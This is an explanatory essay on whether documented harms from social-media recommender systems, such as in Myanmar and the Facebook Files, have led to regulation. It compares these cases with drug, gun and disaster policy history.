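# Do documented algorithmic harms lead to regulation? The record of the recommender controversies

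## What counts as a documented harm and what counts as regulation

Recommender systems are software that ranks and selects what each user sees on services such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), usually to maximise predicted engagement (likes, comments, shares and viewing time). Advertising pays for most of these services, so they earn more when users spend more time on them. Since 2018, UN investigators, journalists, academics and US state attorneys general have blamed recommenders for contributing to mass violence, political radicalization and harm to teenagers. Legislators in Europe and the United States have held hearings, drafted bills and passed some laws. Whether the harms led to the laws depends a good deal on what counts as a harm, as proof of harm, and as a law.

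### How a recommender system works

The big platforms build their feeds in much the same way. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published code in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and found that each time a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Statistical models then predict how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each post, among other actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Along the way it drops posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen or that its safety filters have flagged, and as a final step it inserts advertisements. Meta describes its Facebook feed in nearly the same terms, with more than 100 prediction models contributing to a "relevance score" that sets the order.

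The system's models also train on records of what users did with earlier posts, so users' clicks affect later predictions. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who examined Twitter's 2023 code release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considered these data much more important than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets.

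*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the score as S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the value the platform assigns to that reaction. People at the company choose these weights. Internal documents revealed Facebook's weights for the first half of 2018. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantive comment 30. The table applies these weights to three invented posts with invented probabilities.

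| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Long comment | Score if every reaction counts 1 | Score on the 2018 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photo | 40% | 4% (love) | 2% | 0.46 | 1.20 |
| A neighbour's recipe | 25% | 1% (love) | 1% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| A political accusation | 5% | 6% (angry) | 4% | 0.15 | 1.55 |

With equal weights the accusation comes last. On the 2018 scale it comes first, because 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.55, although nobody wrote a rule in favour of anger. Facebook later cut the angry emoji to 1.5 points and in 2020 planned to cut it to zero. In the example a zero brings the accusation down only to 1.25, still just ahead of the wedding photo, since the comments do most of the work. (The real formula also discounted interactions between people who were not close, to 0.3 of their value for strangers, which the example leaves out.)

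Changing a weight does not always matter this much. X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. Li and Gao tested the new weights in a simulation they had calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. The order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order), and low-credibility sources kept about the same share of exposure.

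### Four controversies and four kinds of record

Four controversies dominate the argument over regulating recommenders. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, where the army and others had committed mass violence. Researchers and journalists argued that YouTube's suggestions gradually led viewers towards extremist channels. In the Facebook Files of 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook staff warned about the effects of its ranking. Families, researchers and attorneys general have blamed Instagram, TikTok and similar services for lost sleep, depression and self-harm among teenagers.

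A harm counts as documented when someone has attributed it to a system in a public record that others can check. These records come from official inquiries, leaked company files, outside studies and trials, and each kind misses some harms.

An official inquiry can interview witnesses and establish with authority that violence took place and who took part, but it has much more trouble establishing what part software played. In March 2018 the chair of the UN mission on Myanmar spoke of the "determining role" of social media, as Time reported. *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018), on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the mission's full report that year as calling the role "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate. The mission also asked for an independent examination of how far posts on Facebook had led to violence offline, which suggests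 its members did not think they had settled the question.

Leaked files are best as evidence of what a company knew and then decided, and weaker as evidence of effects. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, quote data scientists who wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and a memo recording that Mark Zuckerberg would not launch one proposed fix if it cost much engagement. But the figure that a Polish party's posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of Facebook's 2018 change was an estimate by the party's own social media team, which company researchers passed on. The best-known findings can also be selective. For Instagram, the best-known finding was that one in five teenagers said it made them feel worse about themselves, but Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8%*, point out that in the same graph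 37% said it made them feel better.

Outside studies can measure only what is visible to outsiders. Hilbert and colleagues pooled 151 audits, in which researchers query a recommender and classify what comes back, and estimated that 8% to 10% of recommendations were potentially harmful. They called this a level of risk and made no claim about how many people were harmed. Experiments give stronger evidence of cause. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an experiment on Twitter's feed, compared the company's ranking with a plain chronological order. The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and readers felt worse about the other side after seeing them. The experiment provides good evidence about what people saw and felt, but little about what they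 did afterwards.

A trial can force a company to hand over documents and put its executives under oath, which no academic can do. The trial ends in a finding about particular claimants under a particular legal test. In most US civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A settlement ends the case without a finding.

### What the proposed laws would require

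Regulation means binding rules that legislatures or regulators impose on companies. Court orders and settlements can be just as binding on a single company, but they should be counted separately. Proposed regulations differ in how much they would control the ranking itself.

Transparency rules require companies to explain their feeds without requiring them to change the feeds. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and the largest must give vetted researchers access to internal data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) found that none of the explanations so far lists all the data sources or says how the company judges success. Publishing code does not solve this. In the code X released, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where they could not trace the system any further.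 All 30 ranking weights were set to a default of zero and the real values were kept elsewhere, so outsiders could see which reactions the system predicts but not which ones raise a post's ranking.

Risk assessment is a more demanding form of regulation. The DSA requires services with over 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections, public health, fundamental rights and minors. The act lists the design of recommender systems as one source of those risks. A duty of care is similar. It requires a platform to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms, and regulators or courts judge afterwards whether it did. The best-known American example is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that senators first introduced in 2022.

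Other measures change the feed directly. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling users from personal data about their behaviour, and in 2024 New York and California passed laws to restrict children's exposure to "addictive feeds". In *Fixing the Feeds*, Cooper and Arnao (2025) doubt that the usual substitute, a chronological feed, does much good, because it can show users more abuse and untrustworthy material and rewards accounts that post constantly. In the Twitter experiment, users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall but valued the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones. Age-limit laws bar or restrict accounts for users below a set age, which changes who uses the recommender but not how it works.

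The most aggressive proposals would make platforms liable for what their systems amplify. California's SB 771 would have let people sue when an algorithm delivered content that violated the state's civil rights laws. Any such bill in the United States faces an obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. American courts have not settled whether this protection also covers a platform's decision to recommend a post.

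Regulating ranking also faces a First Amendment objection. Withrow and Weissmann (2025), who take a sceptical, free-market position, argue in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* that this means regulating speech, because deciding what to put first is an editorial act. They extend the objection to audits and disclosure rules, arguing that platforms will grow cautious about lawful speech if the findings may be used against them.

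### From a hearing to a law that holds

Several steps separate public attention from a change in what a company does. Legislators hold a hearing, someone introduces a bill, and the legislature may enact it. Companies must comply from the law's date of application, and after that a regulator has to enforce the rules and the courts have to let them stand. Many efforts in the record stopped at one of these steps.

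Hearings are easy to get, and bills are nearly as easy. The Wall Street Journal published the article by Hagey and Horwitz in September 2021, and by 1 December it was in the record of a House hearing. Cooper and Arnao counted more than 75 US bills between 2023 and March 2025 that dealt with the design or operation of algorithms. A little over a dozen, roughly one in six, had become law, though some of the others were still pending.

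A bill can pass one or both chambers and still not become law. The California legislature passed SB 771, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2026 the US House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators regarded as essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA that August, but the two chambers still had to work out their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). A headline saying that Congress had "passed" a children's safety bill would have been only half true, because only the House had passed one, and neither bill yet required platforms to do anything.

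Enforcement against a platform does not always address its recommender. The European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025 for breaches concerning the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned ranking, so the fine does not show that Europe now polices algorithms.

Some laws have also been challenged in court after they were enacted. California enacted its Age-Appropriate Design Code in 2022, and a judge had blocked it by the end of 2025. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited what platforms could remove. The Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' rulings on both laws and sent the cases back.

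Whether a harm led to regulation depends on what counts as regulation. After the first Facebook Files articles, Congress held hearings in under three months, and within about a year members had introduced a bill to create a federal duty of care. As of August 2026, nearly five years after the articles, no such duty had become law. Comparisons between countries or scandals are misleading if they count bills for one and laws in force for the other.

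### Three claims about cause

People who say that a scandal "led to" a law are usually claiming that the harm occurred, that the recommender caused it, and that publicity about the harm caused the law. A case can have strong evidence for one of these claims and weak evidence for the others.

The violence in Myanmar is beyond serious doubt, but the recommender's share in it is much harder to establish. The UN mission also described decades of discrimination and ethnic tension, and people could have used Facebook to spread hatred even if it had shown every post in chronological order. Sceptics also question the recommender's role in polarization in rich countries. Withrow and Weissmann cite an experiment in which users became more likely to click on partisan news after moving from a ranked feed to a chronological one. For teenagers, even the size of the harm is in dispute, yet legislators in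 several places have acted, so proof that the recommender was to blame is evidently not a condition for passing a law.

The claim about publicity needs a different sort of evidence, a believable account of what would have happened without it. It is not enough that a law followed a scandal. If a draft was already before parliament when the story broke, the story can at most have changed the law's text or how quickly it passed. Legislators also copy one another. Withrow and Weissmann note that a number of similar state bills followed California's design code, and a state that copies another might have done so without a scandal of its own. Some laws on content algorithms, such as those in Texas and Florida, grew out of anger that platforms were removing too much conservative speech, so it would be wrong to credit them to reports of online hate.

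Several kinds of evidence can support a claim about what would have happened without the documented harm. Researchers can check whether laws also followed similar harms that drew little coverage, or compare places that received the same news and responded differently. Dated drafts of a bill show whether its text changed after the harm was publicized, and the drafters' papers and speeches may show why. All of this evidence can mislead. Politicians tend to cite famous scandals in support of something they already wanted, and two jurisdictions where the same leaked files were reported also differ in their constitutions, parties and distance from Silicon Valley. Four controversies are too few for any such comparison to be decisive, so evidence from fields with hundreds of disasters and scandals is useful.

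## What studies of disasters and scandals in other fields predict

Many scholars of regulation assume that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, which *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls a "commonplace assertion". Its examples include the gas leak at Bhopal, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the first US food and drug law in 1906, and the birth defects from the sedative thalidomide, which came to light slowly. In the usual account, a dramatic event causes a public outcry, which pushes politicians to regulate. The main rival account, capture theory, holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. The outcry account does not explain why some outcries lead to a statute within months and others only to a hearing. Political scientists have proposed several mechanisms that might explain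 the difference.

### How attention turns into law

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think need action, perhaps because of a statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and with little prospect of success. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and shifts in public mood. Now and then the three meet and a policy window opens, and a "policy entrepreneur" who has been waiting with a proposal can attach it to a current problem. Windows close quickly, so a harm should lead to law soon if a suitable draft exists and probably not at all otherwise. Kingdon's account also implies that the harms most likely to produce laws are those that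 fit a ready solution, which are not necessarily the worst ones.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, rare, harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come), concentrated in one place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The last condition matters because an industry or agency that learns of a problem first has time to prepare an explanation. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events operate differently in different policy domains. Harms from recommenders fit Birkland's definition badly. Teenagers lose sleep gradually, and Facebook's own researchers knew about some of the effects long before the public did. The sudden event in these controversies was usually a publication, such as a leak or a UN report, so the lag before regulation can differ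 by years depending on whether it is measured from the harm or from the publicity.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones try to explain why policy goes unchanged for so long. Small communities of officials, experts and companies make most policy, and they share a view of their subject, often that it is a dull technical matter. While that view lasts, complaints lead to small adjustments. If it changes, critics can take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of government, and each new decision draws in more people. This pattern implies that the lag between harm and regulation will vary widely, with decades of no new laws and then perhaps several in quick succession. It also implies that a harm can matter by changing how people see an industry, even if there is no visible result for years.

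The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about public attention. His 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology" divided it into five stages: a problem exists but few people notice it; the public discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm for solving it; people realise what a solution would cost; interest declines; and the issue gets little attention for a long time, though interest may occasionally revive. If Downs was right, a law that does not pass near the peak of public concern will be much harder to pass later. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea against the record of US government and found that organisational activity peaked when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. That fits the theory, but officials can also create public concern by acting, and the timing alone does not show whether the concern led to the activity or the activity led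 to the concern.

These theories are easier to apply to past events than to future ones, because anyone can identify a policy window after a law has passed and can explain any failed bill by saying that the window was never open.

### The drug law of 1938

In 1933 the United States still regulated medicines under a 1906 law that did not require companies to test a new drug for safety before selling it. That spring Rexford Tugwell, then assistant secretary of agriculture, had officials and a few outside lawyers draft a replacement. Cavers, one of those lawyers, later wrote its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* and called the struggle that followed "a campaign of attrition". Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first bill on 12 June 1933. Medicine makers opposed it, as did magazines that depended on their advertisements. Apple growers feared stricter limits on the lead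 and arsenic that insecticide sprays left on fruit.

The harm was well documented. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assembled an exhibition of useless, dangerous and occasionally lethal products that it had no power to act against under the old law. A newspaper columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". The Senate passed a weakened bill in 1935 and the House passed its own version in 1936, but the bill failed because the chambers could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should police advertising. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but by autumn the House had still not acted.

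In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the dead at 71 adults and 34 children, while Cavers, writing soon after the act passed, gave at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

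Physicians reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October. In the short congressional session that autumn, Copeland introduced a separate bill to bar new drugs from interstate trade until the secretary of agriculture found them not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman wrote a fuller version, and the House committee put it into the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938.

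The drafts are unusually good evidence of what the deaths changed. Cavers held the deaths "directly responsible" for the new-drug provision, and thought the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier bills, including the one Cavers had helped write. The case for crediting the deaths with the whole act is much weaker because, according to Cavers, there was seldom reason to doubt during the five years that Congress would pass some new law.

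Ballentine claims that the deaths hastened the act, which is plausible, but that winter Congress also settled the quarrel over advertising in a separate law that gave the FTC the power it wanted. The House voted for that law in January 1938 and the Senate gave its final approval in March. The quarrel had defeated the bill in 1936, so settling it must account for some of the speed. The deaths also did not deter the apple growers from persuading the House committee to let any federal district court block a food or drug regulation. The House passed the bill with that provision, which negotiators from the two chambers later softened.

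Both witnesses had a stake in the story. Cavers admitted to being "a biased judge", and Ballentine was writing for the magazine of the agency that gained the new powers. But Cavers also reported evidence against the simple account that public outcry forces a law through. The New York Times apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, in 1935, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Newspapers and radio stations had spread warnings about the elixir, but few of their readers and listeners probably knew that a drug bill was before Congress.

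The act came five years after the first bill and eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths. The new-drug section took effect at once. Most of the rest took effect in June 1939, about 20 months after the deaths.

When the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, argued for a new law after the elixir deaths, he also cited two drugs that had been doing damage for years without leading to a statute: dinitrophenol, which had killed and blinded people and was still doing so, and cinchophen, which had caused fatal liver damage. The elixir differed in several ways that match Birkland's definition. It killed its victims, many of them children, within weeks, and they had all taken one product from one company. The American Medical Association's laboratory quickly found the poison. Nobody can tell from a single case which of these features mattered most, or whether the elixir simply arrived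 when a bill was nearly finished.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next big change in US drug law also followed a drug disaster, mostly in other countries. Thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. Ballentine credits the new-drug section of the 1938 law with sparing the United States a disaster on that scale. In October 1962, Congress nevertheless passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to provide evidence that a drug worked, as The Scientist notes.

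Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating what drug companies charged, and his original proposals for the bill dealt largely with prices and patents. After the thalidomide news, Congress turned to safety and testing, and the main price measures dropped out. The news helped change the subject of the 1962 bill, whereas in 1938 the deaths had added a section to a bill whose subject stayed the same.

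The remedy also matched the harm less closely. Thalidomide was dangerous to unborn children, but it worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove that drugs work would not by itself have kept it off the market. People who already had a proposal attached it to the problem that everyone was talking about, much as Kingdon would predict. The case also shows that legislatures sometimes act on harm that happened abroad.

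Historians remember these two episodes because laws followed. To find out how often harms fail to produce laws, researchers have to start from a list of harms and check whether a law followed each one.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

American gun policy is a good place to study how legislatures respond to disasters, because mass shootings are sudden and well reported, and 50 state legislatures can respond to them. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) found that shootings led to more gun bills, but that the effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Republican legislatures enacted more laws that loosened gun restrictions after shootings, while there was no significant effect on the laws enacted by Democratic legislatures. The study compares states over time, so it can show an average response to shootings but not why a particular state passed a particular law.

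In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) calculated a yearly score for each of 14,585 state legislators from their votes on gun bills. They used a list of more than 15,000 bills from 2011 to 2022, which an advocacy group had labelled as weakening, strengthening or not affecting gun control. They then compared the change in scores among legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with the change among those who never had one. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any trend that both groups share.

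The main sample covered 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators. The estimated effect was 0.024 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.732, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.14 to +0.21 standard deviations, which rules out a large average shift but not a small one. There was no detectable effect in either party, for school shootings, or for shootings with nine or more deaths.

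The best-known exception looks weaker when compared with other legislators. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, news reports described how John McKinney, the Republican leader in the Connecticut Senate, worked with Democrats on a strict new gun law. His score moved a long way towards gun control, from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.997 in 2013. But it had already reached −0.972 in 2012, and only two and a half weeks of that year remained after the shooting. Legislators with no shooting in their district made shifts of this size just as often.

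Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had suffered a shooting. One Democrat spoke of using the moment to give meaning to the victims' deaths. One Republican claimed the party had warned that each tweet on gun control would force it to spend a million dollars defending the seat. The researchers could not verify this, but they found that the Republican posted nothing about gun proposals for 181 days after the shooting.

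Because the study compares legislators with each other in the same year, it cannot detect the effect of a shooting that influenced all of them equally, as Sandy Hook might have. It also measures votes, which come late in lawmaking. A shooting could lead someone to write a bill, or a committee chair to let one through, without changing how any legislator votes. Together with the rise in bills that Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found, the evidence suggests that shootings change what legislatures discuss much more than what their members support.

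### Natural hazards across 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, studied whether floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards lead to policy change. Between 2007 and 2015, governments reported their progress on 22 disaster-policy goals to the UN, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each country's average for the first half of the period with its average for the second half. They then checked whether policies improved more in countries where disasters in 2007–2011 were more frequent or more severe than the country's historical average, calculated from a database of 10,976 events.

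Countries hit harder by disasters did not report more improvement, whether severity was measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement. Japan and Chile both suffered losses several times their 30-year average, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries, while Japan, where the losses included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, reported none.

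These scores are weak evidence about law. Governments graded themselves, with no outside check, and an average over 22 goals could easily hide one important new statute. The sample also includes only countries that had some disaster in the period, so it can show that worse disasters did not bring more reform, but not what would have happened without a disaster.

### Two centuries of Swiss floods

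Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and concluded that three of them, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, brought a basic change in policy. These three were also the most expensive, with adjusted damage of 1.4, 1.3 and 2.8 billion Swiss francs. The number of deaths had no clear relationship to policy change. The flood of 1910 killed 27 people and led only to minor adjustments, while the much less deadly flood of 1987 contributed to a 1991 act that put land-use planning ahead of dams and channels.

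Attention explained little, since only the 2005 flood received much press coverage or drew many interventions in parliament. But in all three cases, a group had wanted the change before the flood. Foresters had been blaming deforestation for floods, to little effect, before 1868, and environmental groups had argued against concrete defences for decades before 1987. Change was still slow, taking nine years from the 1868 flood to the 1877 act and four years from 1987 to 1991.

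The 2005 case is the least convincing of the three. The government had set up a national platform on natural hazards in 1997 and published guidelines for the new, integrated approach in 2001, so the flood looks more like confirmation of a change already under way than its cause. A more general problem is that Glaus and colleagues identified the groups that were ready for change mainly from histories written afterwards. Historians tend to pay more attention to campaigners who won, so the study may have missed groups that were ready in 1910.

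Switzerland may not be the only place where money counted for more than deaths. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* suggests this may be because economic damage mobilises powerful business interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources and less influence. If so, recommender harms are less likely to lead to regulation, because the people affected are mostly teenagers, minorities or voters in general, and the businesses with the most money at stake are the platforms and their advertisers.

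### Three rival expectations

The evidence allows three explanations for a law that follows a harm. The harm may have caused the law, meaning that no law would have passed without it. It may have sped up or changed a law that people had already drafted. Or politics may have produced the law, with the harm used as an argument for what a party or coalition already wanted.

| | Harms cause laws | Harms speed up drafted laws | Laws follow politics |
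|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harm | No serious draft | A bill or detailed proposal is pending | Sponsors already want a law, with or without a draft |
| Text of the law | Written around the harm | Old text with new sections that fit the harm | Reflects the sponsors' earlier aims, even where these fit the harm badly |
| Places that receive the same news | Most of them act, and worse harms bring more action | Places with a pending bill act first | Action depends on who governs, and may go in opposite directions |
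| Lag | Long enough to draft a law from nothing | Short from the harm, long from the first draft | Depends on elections and majorities more than on the harm |

The hazard study is evidence against the first expectation, at least the version in which worse harms bring more reform. Gun laws fit the third. The 1938 act as a whole fits the second, but its new-drug section fits the first well, because the bill contained nothing like it before people died. Single provisions are therefore worth examining as well as whole laws, since a leak or an inquiry might add a clause on recommenders to a bill that was going to pass anyway.

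The second and third expectations are harder to tell apart, since a bill is usually pending because some politicians want it. The best evidence would be a change of government between the harm and the law, or two places with similar draft bills and different majorities. Without either, one can check whether a stalled bill advanced after the harm was reported and whether any other obstacle disappeared at the same time, as the advertising dispute did in 1938.

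None of these fields closely resembles recommenders. Floods are not a commercial product, and no lobby defends them. Gun control divides the American parties much more clearly than platform regulation does. Medicines come closest because companies sell them to the public. But a chemist could detect diethylene glycol in a bottle of medicine, while researchers still dispute how much harm a ranking formula has done. Dates are easier to establish than causes, and they can rule out some explanations. The Digital Services Act was already before EU legislators when the Facebook Files appeared, so the Files cannot have prompted the proposal.

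## The policy record after the violence in Myanmar

The violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, is by far the gravest harm in the four controversies. From August 2017 the army, with help from local vigilantes, killed thousands of people, burned hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 survivors into Bangladesh. Several investigations examined Facebook's part in the violence, and the company changed how it worked in the country, but it is hard to find a statute anywhere that responds to what happened. This suggests that worse harms do not necessarily lead to more regulation.

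### Warnings before August 2017

Most people in Myanmar got the internet and Facebook together. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR, reports that under 1% of people had a smartphone or home internet in 2009. By January 2018, about 20 million people used the internet and about 20 million used Facebook. Shops sold phones with Facebook already installed, often with an account the shop owner had set up.

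Activists began complaining to Facebook early in this expansion. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) dates the first warning to November 2012, when Htaike Htaike Aung of a local digital-rights group raised hate speech with the company's director of global public policy. A year later the journalist Aela Callan made the same complaint at the company's headquarters in California. In July 2014 a false post accusing two Muslim men of rape set off deadly riots in Mandalay, and the authorities blocked Facebook on the third day. Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, had heard nothing back from the company while people were dying, but it answered immediately when he wrote about the block.

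At the time, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator, who worked in Dublin. After the riots it had its content rules translated and supported "flower speech" stickers that users could post under hateful messages. In May 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Myanmar, told staff at headquarters that Facebook might play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the comparison in January 2017.

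On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts, and the army responded with what it called clearance operations. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analysed material posted on 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017. According to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, the investigators found clear evidence that the military had secretly run the hate speech campaign.

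### What the UN mission could prove

The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission in March 2017, five months before the worst of the killing, but Myanmar never let it in. The Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses, satellite images, authenticated videos and documents, and more than 250 consultations with diplomats, researchers and others. The mission used a "reasonable grounds" standard, which required enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to conclude that an incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. This is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

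Interviews of this kind are good evidence of a massacre, because survivors can describe what soldiers did, but poor evidence of what the soldiers, or the neighbours who joined them, had been reading. The mission was therefore careful in what it wrote about Facebook. It called the role of social media significant, described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech by country. The mission had experienced the slow response itself when its staff repeatedly reported a post that called a human rights defender a national traitor for allegedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for the person's death.

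The mission did not study the recommender. Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, later told Amnesty International that it had no information at the time about how Facebook's algorithms worked. Its findings therefore show that people used Facebook to spread hatred on a large scale, but not how many more people saw that hatred because of the ranking.

### From failed moderation to ranking

Two other inquiries in 2018 focused on posts that Facebook had failed to remove. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. One user had proposed setting refugees on fire in a comment under a picture of them landing in Indonesia. That comment appeared 11 days after Mark Zuckerberg had answered US senators' questions about Myanmar. A company official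 admitted to Stecklow that its automated systems struggled with the way Burmese fonts often appear on screens. Reuters worked with the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, and anyone could check the examples. But a collection of posts cannot show how widely the ranking system distributed them.

BSR had better access to the company. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. It concluded that posts had been linked to violence, but that the relationship was "not fully understood". The safety risks it listed were mostly harmful posts and accounts that Facebook might fail to find and remove, and none concerned the ranking. BSR did advise Facebook to study how hate speech spread through its network, which would have been a first step towards examining the ranking.

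BSR's most consequential judgement was that Facebook's products were only "linked" to the harm because, in its view, users had done the damage. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to remedy it. A company whose products are only linked to the harm should use its influence to reduce it but need not provide a remedy. Some news outlets reported the study as a confession by Facebook, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called it "anodyne".

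Amnesty rejected the classification four years later, arguing that if Facebook's own recommender had pushed hateful posts to more people, the company had contributed to the harm and owed the victims a remedy. Amnesty interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees and twelve other people, including former staff of the company, by then renamed Meta. It also analysed internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed in 2021.

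Amnesty's evidence about ranking in Myanmar itself is suggestive but thin for the years up to 2017. Activists noticed that the flower stickers seemed to make hateful posts more visible, because the software counted each sticker as engagement. An aid worker remembered that the angriest posts of 2017 came first in the feed. The most specific document, from 2020, records that more than 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, a nationalist monk whom Facebook had supposedly banned in 2018, came from "chaining", in which the software picks and plays the next video. Amnesty acknowledged that most of the leaked papers were written after 2017. In one from 2019, an employee asked what happens when a company brings virality to places where people already believe the worst of vulnerable ethnic groups, and answered: "The honest answer is we don't know."

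Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "substantially contributed" is an inference from how the software generally behaved. The inference is reasonable, since the feed rewarded engagement and hateful posts drew plenty of it. But hatred also spread in ways that did not depend on the ranking. In September 2017 chain messages warned Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack, and mobs then attacked Muslim houses and a mosque in two towns. The army paid to promote its commander's page. Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which paid publishers according to clicks and views, attracted many clickbait sites. In 2015 six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate media, and by 2018 none were.

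Facebook's records of who saw which posts in 2017, and why, could help separate these effects. When Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta declined to answer, citing litigation.

### What Facebook changed

Facebook's main response was to hire people and remove accounts. By the autumn of 2018 it had more than 60 Burmese and Myanmar-focused staff and planned to have 100 by the end of the year. In July it changed its global rules so that it could delete misinformation that might contribute to violence. Previously it had usually just shown such posts less prominently. In August, the month the UN mission first published its findings, it removed 18 Facebook accounts and 52 pages and banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. According to *How Facebook contributes to Myanmar violence*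 (Wibisono and Manurung, 2018), the removed accounts and pages had almost 12 million followers.

The company also reported that in the second quarter of 2018 its own systems found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017. Facebook (2018) added that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in the third quarter. These numbers measure the company's activity. Without an estimate of how much hate speech remained, they are weak evidence of what users saw.

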